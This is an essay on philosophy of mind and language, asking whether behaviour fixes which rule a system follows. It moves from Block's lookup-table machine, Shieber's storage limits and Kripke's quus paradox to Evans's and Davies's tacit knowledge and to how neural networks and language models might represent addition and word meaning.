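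The list of numbers fits on one page, but the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, which is higher than the usual estimates. Even then, every atom would have to hold 10^100 sums. An incomplete book would be useless, because even with 10^20 entries, roughly the most that anyone could store at the time, the chance of finding a random list in it would be 1 in 10^180.

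A pamphlet setting out the school method of addition would work in place of the lookup table. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they don't realise that the symbols stand for numbers.

Levesque also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person in the room could add the whole list by using this device repeatedly and keeping track of the carries. This counts as addition too, because it is the school method in base ten billion, with each ten-digit number treated as a single digit. But someone who had to add only two ten-digit numbers, and used the device once, would just be looking up the answer. So the same device can supply whole answers for one task and be part of a rule for another. Levesque's criterion is whether the procedure would extend, with little change, to lists of any length.

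Levesque concludes that any procedure small enough to exist must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that we would call any such procedure addition. This is plausible, but it leaves open which procedure a system uses. Two multiplication procedures, for example, can give the same products but take very different numbers of steps. The school method takes on the order of n² steps for two n-digit numbers, while a method that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962 takes on the order of n^1.58. For thousand-digit numbers, that is roughly a million steps against fewer than sixty thousand.

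In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Stuart Shieber calculated the longest conversation that a table could cover under the laws of physics. English carries about 5 bits of information per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute, which gives 16.7 bits per second. After t seconds, the machine must therefore be ready for about 2^(16.7t) different conversations, and it needs at least one bit of storage for each. If its store is a sphere of radius r that holds αr³ bits, the longest test it can pass is

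t = log₂(αr³) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber set α by assuming one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10^-35 metres, which is far denser than any real storage. A radius of 6.9 billion light-years, based on the age of the universe, then gives 36.6 seconds. A radius ten times larger adds only 0.6 seconds, because each extra second multiplies the number of conversations by about 100,000.

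The machine also has to consult its store before it can reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the distant parts of a store that size would be useless. If a signal must have time to reach the edge and come back, the largest useful radius is about 13.5 light-seconds, which is enough for a test of about 27 seconds. This limit no longer depends on the size or age of the universe. A store one mile in radius, holding a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would be enough for a test of 5.6 seconds.

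Shieber concludes that such a short exchange is not a Turing test, so the memorising machine is no objection to the test. He is right if the worry is that a real machine might pass by using a complete table. That may have been Turing's only concern. According to Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, Turing never defined thinking and needed to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks.

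But the limit does not refute Block's thesis about the concept of intelligence. Daniel Dennett had suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential increase in the resources required. Block replied that this makes intelligence depend on how the machine works, as psychologism does.

Block also described a machine that grows much more slowly than a table. It copies a particular person by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. If it could do this for an hour, it could perhaps do it for ten years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block doubted that such a machine would be thinking but admitted that he had not fully argued the point, and intuitions are much less clear here than about the table. Still, the example shows that ruling out tables because of their size does not establish that the remaining machines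 are intelligent.

### Where the entries come from

Somebody or something must have worked out every reply in the table before the conversation began. Drew McDermott (2013) asked how this could be done, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. If the judge may type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, there are about 10^367 possible messages, so a table for a conversation with fifty exchanges needs more than 10^17,000 entries.

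McDermott objects that Block's team of programmers would be cheating. If a hidden actor answers the judge live, then obviously no machine has passed the test. Now suppose 10^367 actors each prepare a reply to one possible next message, and the machine plays back whichever reply fits. The actors could work two messages ahead, or three, until they had prepared the whole conversation before it started. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the cheating stops, since the judge is always talking to the actors with a delay. Block had compared the machine to a two-way radio but thought it crucially different because the judge's words never reach the people who think of the replies. McDermott's series makes this difference look less important. But the series still fits Block's view that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, and it gives no reason to credit the table with any.

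McDermott then describes a way to make the table without actors. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and contains a store of beliefs, which it updates after every message. A second program could automatically rewrite the first by creating a separate branch for every possible first message, running the model on each one in advance, and writing the reply into that branch. It would then do the same for every possible second message within each branch, and so on for an hour's worth of messages. The result would be Block's table, a list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and then this, reply with that", with no calculation left to do.

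Compilers, which prepare programs to run on a computer, routinely make small changes of this kind to save time. For example, they may replace a loop that runs three times with three copies of its contents. McDermott argues that the behaviour stays the same throughout and that there is no plausible step at which the program would stop having mental states. So if the original model had mental states, we cannot simply dismiss the possibility that the table has them too.

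The difficulty with this argument is that many small steps can remove something completely. The program starts with one record that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, and consults it whenever a question calls for it. By the end, the record is gone and "Herb" appears in an enormous number of separate entries. Editing the record would have changed every answer about her husband, whereas editing an entry changes only one. McDermott recognises that the store of beliefs disappears, but holds that the beliefs survive in the overall pattern of replies. That may satisfy a behaviourist. But if we want to know whether the machine represents a fact or a rule as it answers, it matters that the representation was used beforehand to produce the entries and is no longer there.

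David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argue that the machine's defect lies in how its states cause one another. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their 2007 textbook, they point out that what a person thinks now depends in rich ways on what that person thought earlier. In the table, every entry exists before the conversation starts, and earlier events affect only which entry the machine uses next. They compare this to a roast duck recipe that ends with a line that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe determines which page the cook reads next but does not affect what is on that page.

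McDermott answers that every computer passes through a series of states, so the table differs from an ordinary program only in detail. But one of McDermott's examples suggests that the detail is important. To handle a judge who types "My name is Pradeep. Remember that", the table needs a separate, complete set of continuations for each name the judge might give. An ordinary program can store the name in a single slot and use one set of continuations for everybody. McDermott does not allow the table to use such slots, because it would then no longer be a simple list of conversations. The slot saves space because it holds the name separately from the rest of the conversation, and the program can use the name wherever it matters.

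### How much a neural network could store

The argument from size also applies to neural networks. For example, a table for adding two ten-digit numbers has 10^20 entries. Each sum is a whole number below 2 × 10^10, which takes about 34 bits to record, so the answers alone take about 3.4 × 10^21 bits.

John Morris and colleagues measured in 2025 how much a language model can memorise by training models on random strings of bits. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can reproduce them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits for each parameter, meaning each adjustable number in the network. At that rate, complete tables for adding two numbers would need networks of these sizes:

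| Digits in each number | Entries | Bits for the answers | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 3 million |
| 4 | 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^9 | 400 million |
| 5 | 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^11 | 49 billion |
| 10 | 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^21 | about 10^21 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that turns months into numbers, has about eight billion parameters. It could hold the complete addition table for four-digit numbers if it stored nothing else, but not the table for five-digit numbers. Using the same entry for 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 would only halve the size of the table. The model is about a hundred billion times too small to hold the table for ten-digit numbers.

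The model might instead store only some of the ten-digit sums. Its whole capacity would hold about 800 million answers, so the chance that it had stored a randomly chosen sum would be less than one in a hundred billion. A few correct answers to random ten-digit sums are therefore enough to rule out a table of whole answers, whether complete or partial. The sums have to be random because a tester who chose round numbers or familiar examples might pick sums that appeared in the training data.

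This calculation treats the answers as unrelated, like the random strings. Sums are closely related, and a network that uses the relations needs very little storage. The school method's 200 entries take up fewer than 900 bits. A network could also divide each number into groups of three digits and look up the sum of each pair of groups, with or without a carry. That would take two million entries, or about six million parameters at the measured rate. Or it could store common sums and work out the rest, or use one process to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digits. All of these would fit easily into a small model and could give the same answers. Researchers have found partial tables working alongside other mechanisms inside language models, so such mixtures are plausible.

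The argument from size makes behaviour better evidence about minds than Block's example might suggest. If a person or a language model converses sensibly for an hour on subjects of the judge's choosing, we can be sure that it is not working from a complete table. Shieber argued in 2006 that a Turing test can reveal conditions for intelligence that go beyond behaviour, and the limit on storage shows how. The judge sees only the replies but also knows roughly how much the speaker could have stored, and can combine the two to draw a conclusion about what is happening inside. That conclusion is mostly about what the speaker is not doing. If Block is right that some ways of producing sensible replies involve no intelligence, the judge still needs a reason to think that the speaker is not using a compact method of that kind.

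## The case that behaviour never fixes the rule

A network that adds column by column would give the same sums as one that adds in groups of three digits, and both would be small enough to build. W. V. Quine raised this kind of problem about grammar in 1970. In 1982 Saul Kripke raised the more radical problem that a person's answers may not even settle which function the person is computing.

### Fitting and guiding

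Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English, one from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin and the other from a grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that both grammars allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences and that the boys at both schools end up talking alike. A grammar fits speech if it describes it truly, so both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers, but neither guides most of them, because most can't state the rules of English.

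Chomsky held that native speakers follow rules they cannot state, and that of two grammars that generate the same sentences, only one may be correct, because only one is implicitly in the speakers' minds. Quine agreed that speakers must have some recursive habit for building sentences, since their repertoire is infinite. He objected only to the claim that they unconsciously prefer one set of rules to an equivalent set. In his view, English speakers obey every grammar that fits their sentences, in the same sense that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies.

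Two small grammars for lists of names show the difficulty:

- Grammar L: a list is a name, or a list followed by "and" and a name.
- Grammar R: a list is a name, or a name followed by "and" and a list.

Grammars L and R both allow only "Ann", "Ann and Bill", "Ann and Bill and Carl" and so on without end. But L brackets the third example as [Ann and Bill] and Carl, while R brackets it as Ann and [Bill and Carl]. Asking speakers which lists sound right or what they mean will never distinguish the two grammars, because both allow the same lists and the same three people are on the list either way.

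Quine considered asking speakers which bracketing is the real one, but they would have to understand the question, and linguists who lack a test for real constituents don't understand it themselves. He thought it more promising to look at which inferences or rewordings speakers accept. Suppose we replace the names with numbers and "and" with "minus". "Nine minus four minus two" is 3 if bracketed as in L and 7 if bracketed as in R. Most people say 3, which seems to support L, but someone who brackets as in R could also reach 3 by adding up the numbers after the first and subtracting the total, since 9 − (4 + 2) = 3. Extra evidence narrows the choice, but changing another part of the theory can sometimes make both bracketings fit the evidence again.

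Linguists also have a practical reason to use brackets. The words "Plato was bald" occur in "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald", but they are not a proper part of that sentence, and a grammar that brackets the proper parts can use them to build further sentences. Quine accepted this, and pointed out that this reason holds whether or not speakers have any preference between such grammars. He allowed that an inquiry might one day convince him that speakers have such a preference, but he first wanted to know what would count as evidence for it.

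### Plus and quus

Kripke's argument, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, is about addition. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody now asks Jones for 68 + 57, and Jones answers 125. A sceptic suggests that Jones has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All of Jones's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If Jones meant quus and wants to go on in the same way, Jones should answer 5. Kripke thought anyone who seriously believed that Jones meant quus would be crazy, but if the claim is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. The sceptic allows Jones perfect knowledge of everything Jones has done or had in mind, so more evidence wouldn't settle the question.

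Jones might reply that they learned a general method, not a list of sums. In Kripke's example, Jones counts out x marbles and then y marbles, pushes the two heaps together and counts the result. But perhaps Jones meant "quount" by "count". Sprevak (2008) explains in *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis* that to quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items. In that case, the answer is 5. Any explanation of "count" will use further words, which the sceptic can reinterpret too.

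A more promising reply appeals to Jones's dispositions, meaning what Jones would have said if asked. Jones was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, which rules out quus as first defined. The sceptic can then define a new quus that differs from addition only for numbers so long that Jones would die before reading them. Jones has no disposition to add those numbers, so Jones's dispositions fit both addition and the new quus.

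People also have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake. But if dispositions fix the meaning, Smith means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer. Kripke added that a disposition concerns what people will answer, whereas meaning addition concerns what they should answer.

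Asking what people would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no mistakes, does not repair the account, because both conditions assume what we set out to explain. A mistake is an answer that departs from the function the person means, so we can't exclude mistakes without already knowing that function. There are also many ways to enlarge a brain to give it more memory, and some would produce a creature that gives sums while others would produce one that gives 5. To choose the enlargement that keeps Jones's rule the same, we must already know what his rule is.

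Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". On the solution he found in Wittgenstein, people can still say that Jones means addition, even though there is no fact about Jones of the kind the sceptic asked for.

### Machines that break down

Kripke also considered machines, which might seem to be in a better position than Jones because they have programs. He discussed them in a long footnote to the book and in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the theory that mental states are like the states of a program and could occur in very different materials. Functionalists have to say what makes a physical process count as, for example, multiplying, and he rejected three answers.

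The simplest claim is that the machine gives the product of any two numbers. But a real machine has limited storage, and so a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can add numbers of any length, because it only has to store the carry, but it cannot multiply them. Suppose it has k states, reads the digits from the right, and has to multiply 10^n by itself, writing one digit of the answer for each pair it reads. After it reads the two 1s, it receives only zeros, and it must write n − 1 zeros followed by a 1. If n is greater than k, it enters some state twice while writing the zeros. Because the input is still all zeros, it then repeats the same cycle of states and never writes the 1.

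The functionalist may say instead that the machine runs the program of a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape. Kripke answered that this program is an abstract object, and that any physical machine running it will sometimes make errors and eventually stop working. The machine's outputs over its whole life will therefore fit many functions, including "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe.

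That leaves the answer that the machine would always give the product if it didn't malfunction or break down. Burgess regards Kripke's reply as the most important point in the lecture. An object malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and its physics alone doesn't settle what that is. For example, an adding machine whose carrying peg has snapped might print 28 for 19 + 19. The machine is broken if it is supposed to add, but it works perfectly if it is supposed to add columns without carrying, and in that case replacing the peg would break it.

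We can ask what the designers of an ordinary calculator intended. Kripke imagined an object that fell from the sky and had no designers. The brain has none either, unless a god designed it and has told us what it is for. So the claim that a brain would multiply if nothing went wrong already assumes that the brain has a program, because going wrong means departing from one.

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of physical computation can avoid this objection without becoming circular. One can describe favourable conditions without using the word "malfunction". For example, the adding machine prints 38 when all its pegs are whole and 28 when one has snapped, and both are physical facts. Kripke could accept these facts and still ask why the machine's behaviour with whole pegs sets the standard for its behaviour with a snapped one. His argument is therefore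 weaker against claims about what a machine would do than against claims that it has made an error.

### A network that nobody programmed with the rule

A trained network falls between the calculator and the object from the sky, because engineers choose its training target but don't write its procedure. Budding (2025) notes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that such a network does not look up rules stored separately from its weights.

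Suppose engineers train a network on sums of numbers with up to three digits and penalise every wrong answer. If the network then gives 835 for 478 + 356, it has made an error in a plain sense, because training would have pushed the weights away from that answer. But training penalised no answers to four-digit sums. The training examples fit addition, but they also fit a function that adds shorter numbers correctly and gives 5 whenever a number has more than three digits. The engineers wanted the network to add, but their intention is not part of the network. Appealing to the designers' purpose is even harder with language models, because they learn to predict text, and some of that text contains wrong sums.

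Engineers can often run the same weights on longer inputs, which gives networks an advantage over Jones and removes part of the worry about finite dispositions. The worry about error remains. If a network's sums are correct up to 5,000 digits and wrong at 6,000, its weights explain every digit it prints, but they don't determine whether it is adding and making mistakes or computing some other function perfectly.

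A language model can also recite the school method of addition when asked. By Quine's standard, reciting the rule is not enough for the model to be guided by it, because the rule may not cause its answers.

Testing a network on more inputs can resolve some uncertainty about which rule it follows. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its behaviour may fit both the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules. But no new list of names would distinguish grammar L from grammar R, and no sum that anyone lives to try would distinguish addition from a quus that differs from it only on large enough numbers.

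### Which function and which procedure

Marr's distinction between what a machine computes and how it does so separates the two problems. Sprevak draws a similar distinction, which goes back to the logician Alonzo Church, between a function as a set of input-output pairs and a function as a method of producing them. One method of squaring a number is to multiply it by itself. Another is to add up that many odd numbers, starting from 1, so 3 squared is 1 + 3 + 5.

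Addition and quus give different outputs for 68 and 57, and Kripke asked what makes one of them the function Jones has in mind. Quine's problem is about the method used to compute a function, and it remains even when everybody agrees on the function. We might be certain that a machine multiplies and still not know whether it uses the school method or Karatsuba's faster one. Knowing the method would settle the function, provided it is already clear what each basic step amounts to. The "quount" argument is meant to show that further instructions can never make this clear.

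Chomsky replied to Quine that linguistics is in the same position as every other science. Evidence never proves a theory in physics either, and physicists don't conclude that there is no truth about the matter. He also thought linguists have far more evidence than speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable. For example, if all children start with the same innate equipment for language, a fact about Japanese may count against a proposed grammar of English. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers think this answered Quine, but King disagrees. Slezak (2007) calls Quine's objection the most persistent one against treating grammars as psychologically real, and notes that Stephen Stich and John Searle made it too.

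Peterson (2022), in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, gives the Quinean response to a similar reply about translation. On this response, physics has facts that make its claims true or false, whether or not anyone knows them, but translation has none. This seems too strong for procedures. Two sealed adding machines may produce identical answers by different mechanisms, and they differ whether or not anyone opens them. If L and R describe different mechanisms in speakers, Chomsky is right that the choice between them is an ordinary empirical question, although he still has to explain to Quine what in a speaker would make L true and R false. His reply does not answer Kripke's problem, because the sceptic has already granted Jones all the evidence there could be.

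### Idealised laws and single steps

Jerry Fodor replied to Kripke in 1990 that scientists routinely use idealised laws without knowing everything about the ideal case. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no room and do not attract one another. Nobody can say in detail what a world with such molecules would be like, but the behaviour of real gases supports the law well. Psychologists might have equally good reasons to say that a person with unlimited memory would give the sum of any two numbers.

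Fodor's reply is a good answer to the worry that nobody knows what a larger brain would do. Physicists can state the ideal conditions without mentioning the gas law, and real gases come closer to the law as the pressure falls. Likewise, people make fewer errors in long sums when they have more paper and more time, and we can describe those conditions without mentioning addition. But a real gas that departs from the law has not made a mistake, whereas Smith has. The reply therefore supports a claim about what Jones would do under certain conditions, but it doesn't explain why that is what Jones means. It also doesn't solve Quine's problem, since two procedures that give the same answers fit the same law about answers.

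Another difficulty is that the ideal conditions may no longer describe the same person. Simon Blackburn compared Jones to a fragile glass, which would break if someone struck it near a distant star, even though no one will ever take it there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be physically the same in both places, while Jones would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain Jones might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't credit Jones with that ability now. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) similarly deny that people have a disposition to follow the rule and that their other dispositions merely mask it. Their reason is that some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person.

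In 2020, Jared Warren proposed a way to account for large numbers without supposing that Jones has greater capacities. Guardo's *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (2021) illustrates it with a very slow adder who is adding 714,231,723,055,439 and 231,135,230,349,825 and will die before reaching the fourteenth column. This person has no disposition to produce the whole answer but is disposed to take the fourteenth step, which is only to add 1 and 3 and write down the result. Warren holds that the single-step dispositions, linked together, amount to a composite disposition to give the correct sum, and that Jones has such a disposition for every pair of numbers.

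The proposal answers the worry about finite dispositions well. Column addition has only 200 different steps, and Jones can perform them all, so a quus-like exception among them could not go undetected. The sceptic would have to say that Jones takes a step differently in some remote column. But if Jones responds only to two digits and a carry, and not to the number of the column, nothing would cause that difference.

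Warren's reply to Kripke works only if Jones really adds by columns. A system that looked up whole answers would have no such steps to link. The reply therefore depends on knowing something about Jones's procedure, which is what Quine asked about. Jones's final answers don't supply that knowledge, because steps that handle three digits at a time would combine into the same function.

Warren also needs to account for mistakes. He counts only the dispositions a person shows in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, when nothing is interfering with their thinking, and he requires that they keep reaching the same answer when they check it. For long sums, the first condition should apply to single steps, because someone who gets 99.9% of columns right will get only about 37% of thousand-digit sums entirely right, and fewer than one in twenty thousand sums of ten thousand digits.

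The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could satisfy all these conditions while meaning some quus-like function and consistently miscomputing it. Guardo asks why people's sober answers fix the meaning, when they are also disposed to give other answers when drunk or tired. One possible answer is that the sober steps help explain the drunken answers, as lapses in an otherwise orderly procedure, but not vice versa. That seems a good reason to describe Jones as adding if we want to know how Jones works. Guardo would reply that it still doesn't show why Jones ought to give the sober answer, and I see no way to derive that from Warren's conditions alone.

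### Simplicity

Kripke had several answers to the common objection that Jones means addition because quus is needlessly complicated. Nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and if the measure is a human one, the sceptic can ask what we mean by "simple". People also don't seem to discover what they mean by "plus" by comparing hypotheses about their own past answers.

Whether a function counts as simple can depend on which operations we treat as basic. Let x quus* y be x + y when both numbers are less than 57, and x + y + 1 otherwise. We would describe quus* as addition with an exception, but someone whose basic operation is quus* would describe addition as quus* with an exception, because they would subtract 1 from the result whenever either number is 57 or more.

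David Lewis tried to avoid this by appealing to differences in nature that do not depend on human vocabulary. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, and that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, so it is less eligible to be what someone means. Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness that fits physical properties also fits mathematical functions. Burgess compares Lewis's idea to a crystal that splits along its own planes wherever a hammer taps it, and says he finds the idea incredible.

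Lewis also remarked, more modestly, that nothing in Jones constitutes an intention to treat large numbers differently. Similarly, an adding machine that switched to printing 5 at some point would need a part that detects when to switch, and we could look for that part. Simplicity would then help us predict what we are likely to find inside the machine, but it would not determine which rule the machine follows.

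Against Quine's problem simplicity does less. Quine considered the suggestion that speakers must share the same rules because any alternative would be hopelessly complex, and said that it "gets us nowhere". If it is true, linguists can simply write the simplest grammar that fits and need no doctrine about unconscious rules. The doctrine has a point only where two grammars are about equally manageable, as L and R are, and there simplicity cannot choose. Evans proposed to choose by the causal structure of speakers' dispositions, an answer that Wright (1986) examines in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*

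## The case that causal structure fixes the rule

Evans set out this answer in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using a language small enough for anyone to memorise in full. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" applies to bald things, then "Fa" means that John is bald.

### Two theories of a hundred sentences

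There are at least two ways to state what all the sentences mean:

- A list with a hundred axioms, one for each sentence.
- A compositional theory with twenty-one axioms. Ten give the references of the names and ten give the meanings of the predicates. The last is a rule of combination, by which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to.

Both theories give every sentence the same meaning. The list is a lookup table, but a speaker could easily learn it, so Davidson's objection to infinite lists doesn't apply, and neither does the objection that a table would be too large to exist. If a speaker who has memorised the list still differs from one who works out each sentence's meaning from its words, the difference cannot depend on the list being infinite or too large.

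Evans had to explain what it would mean for a speaker to have one theory rather than the other. The speaker's judgements about the sentences don't show which theory they have, because both theories predict the same hundred judgements. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter that compares understanding pictures with understanding sentences, points out that even the memoriser is, in a weak sense, disposed to treat "a" as a name for John, because the memoriser takes all ten sentences containing "a" to be about John.

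Evans therefore required dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, in which one underlying state helps to cause all the relevant judgements. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if they have a state that helps to lead them, whenever they hear "a" combined with a predicate and tacitly know what that predicate applies to, to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John has the corresponding property. Tacit knowledge of a predicate works the same way, across all the names whose reference the speaker tacitly knows.

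The memoriser has a hundred separate states, each of which produces one judgement. The compositional speaker has twenty states, each of which contributes to ten sentences, and each sentence draws on two of them. Both make the same judgements, but the causal structures that produce them are different. Evans can use this difference to answer Quine, who demanded to know what could make one of two equivalent grammars the speaker's own.

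### Learning and losing words

Evans thought a full account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter, but he also described evidence we could collect without one. Suppose a speaker knows the whole language except the tenth name, "j", and then learns that "Fj" means that Jane is bald. A compositional speaker should now understand the other nine sentences containing "j" without further teaching, whereas a memoriser will have learned only that one sentence.

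Forgetting and brain damage provide similar evidence. A compositional speaker who loses the state for "a" loses ten sentences together, and one who loses a name and a predicate loses nineteen. If each sentence had its own state and the damage were random, the chance that ten lost sentences would all share a name, or all share a predicate, would be about one in 870 billion.

This evidence is still behavioural, in that an observer can collect it from outside. But the two theories agree only on how the speaker responds to each sentence at one time, and this evidence concerns how those responses change. Two speakers might agree about all hundred sentences today and disagree tomorrow after the same lesson or injury.

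Learning is the less clear case, because a lesson is itself an input. We could treat a speaker's whole history of lessons and questions as a single long input, and a table with an entry for every such history, like Block's conversation machine, would then imitate someone who learns words in families. An injury changes the system directly instead of giving it an input, so to predict the effects we need to know something about how the system works inside. Evans's evidence therefore goes beyond ordinary behaviour, because it shows how behaviour changes when something alters its causes.

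Wright agreed that such data would be highly significant. He even thought Evans had deferred too much to brain science, since patterns of learning and loss would guide our choice of a theory of the brain in the first place. But he noted that philosophers who wrote theories of meaning had hardly ever used this kind of data. They relied on their own sense of what sentences mean and took their grammatical categories more or less from the logician Gottlob Frege.

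### Wright's objection and the hundred compartments

Wright mainly objected that the data would not justify axioms about words. We could keep the list of a hundred sentences and add purely causal claims, such as that a single brain state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing "a". The list would describe what the speaker understands and the causal claims would explain the pattern of learning and loss, so we would not need an axiom about what "a" refers to.

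Wright also noticed that Evans had described twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms. Someone with all twenty dispositions already knows how to interpret any name combined with any predicate, so the rule of combination has no state of its own, even though nothing can be derived from the theory without it. Wright also objected that the account was circular, because Evans explained tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates and vice versa. He granted that this matches our ordinary idea of understanding a word, but he wanted the dispositions described without presupposing them.

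Davies avoided the circle in 1987 with a definition that mentions only judgements about whole sentences. The axioms that give the meanings of "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" also give the meaning of "Harry is happy". If a speaker tacitly knows those axioms, the states that cause their judgements about the first two sentences must together be enough to cause their judgement about the third. The same condition applies whenever the axioms for some sentences also give the meaning of another.

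However, Davies found a counterexample to his own definition. In it, a person's brain has a hundred compartments, each of which stores the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid in which each row holds the sentences with one name and each column holds those with one predicate. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. If a row is blocked, the person can no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing that row's name. The flow of nutrients that keeps "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" available is also enough for "Harry is happy". The person therefore satisfies the definition and loses words just as Evans described, but has only a lookup table.

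Davies added a condition about revision to exclude such cases. Suppose the speaker discovers that "a" refers to Fred and corrects their understanding of one sentence containing "a". In a compositional speaker, the correction also changes how the other nine sentences with "a" are understood. In the grid, it changes the contents of only one compartment, because the nutrients that the compartments share do not determine their contents.

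According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophical blog post, Davies also used revision to distinguish the twenty-one-axiom theory from one with twenty, in which each predicate's axiom includes its own instructions for combining with a name. Suppose people started using these sentences to talk about the past, so that "Fa" meant that John used to be bald. In the twenty-one-axiom theory, revising the separate rule of combination would change all hundred sentences, but the twenty-axiom theory would need ten revisions, one for each predicate. The twenty-first axiom therefore affects how many revisions are needed, which partly answers Wright's complaint about the number of states.

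The grid also weakens Wright's main objection. A single state, the flow of nutrients along a row, is involved whenever this person understands a sentence containing "a", so Wright's causal claim is also true of the table. We can distinguish the compositional speaker only by adding that the shared state makes the speaker take these sentences to be about John. Wright could describe that state in physical terms, but the physical facts that matter are the ones that have the same function as the axiom "a refers to John".

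Revision may not be enough, according to the blog post, because another coincidence might produce the same pattern of revisions, just as the nutrients produced the same pattern of losses. For example, rewriting one compartment might automatically rewrite the rest of its row. But then the compartments would share some processing, so the system would no longer be a pure lookup table. The doubt is more serious if it concerns whether the shared process carries information about reference or merely happens to have the right effects.

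Another complaint in the post is that tacit knowledge of this kind "isn't any form of knowledge". Evans largely agreed. A rat that avoids a poisonous food will do nothing else with its supposed belief that the food is poisonous. A person with that belief can use it to protect their family, harm an enemy or build up resistance with small doses. Tacit knowledge of what "a" refers to is like the rat's disposition, because it is used only to interpret sentences. Calling it knowledge may be misleading, but it can still be used to answer Quine, since that requires only a difference in causes. It does mean that Evans has no reply to Kripke. If the state for "a" sometimes makes a tired speaker think of Harry, its causal role includes this effect as well as the usual one, and does not determine which is the mistake.

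Wright himself suggested starting with a program that could do the job and then asking how a creature embodies it. He compared this to studying homing pigeons. We can work out how a device might find its way home using what a pigeon can sense, without supposing that pigeons believe any theory of navigation. The states that embody the program need not match its axioms one for one. This would suit neural networks, whose units seldom correspond to separate rules. But Wright admitted that someone still had to explain what it means for a system to embody information.

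### Davies's three conditions

Davies applied the idea to neural networks in a 1990 paper, "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks". On his account, tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than behaviour that fits the rule, but less than a stored statement of it. Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

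- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must represent something. Several inputs may then share a meaning, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" both concern where the tower is.
- Causal systematicity: where several steps from input to output follow a common pattern, one mechanism inside the system must take part in all of them. Davies called this mechanism a causal common factor.
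- Syntactic structure: inputs that share a meaning must also share some physical property that brings the common mechanism into play. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

A machine that reads punched cards could meet the third condition if every card about the Eiffel Tower had a hole in the same place and that hole always released the same lever.

Davies thought networks of the usual kind fail this condition. They represent a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" may produce a slightly different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that they will engage the same mechanism. So the network fails the second condition too and has no tacit knowledge of the rule.

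This verdict seems too severe, because it classes such networks with a memorised list even when they respond correctly to sentences that were not in their training data. It also depends on which part of the network we examine. A transformer usually starts with the same list of numbers for a token wherever it occurs, so the word "coffee" could meet even the strict condition at the input. The condition is harder to meet for paraphrases, which may share a meaning without sharing any words.

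### Budding's argument from the Eiffel Tower

Budding (2025) proposes a weaker third condition, that a model must place inputs with similar meanings near one another in its vector space. Each vector is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text, and two vectors are near when their numbers are similar. Words that occur in similar contexts acquire similar vectors during training. Budding argues that nearby vectors lead the model to process the inputs in the same way, which is what Davies wanted from a shared property.

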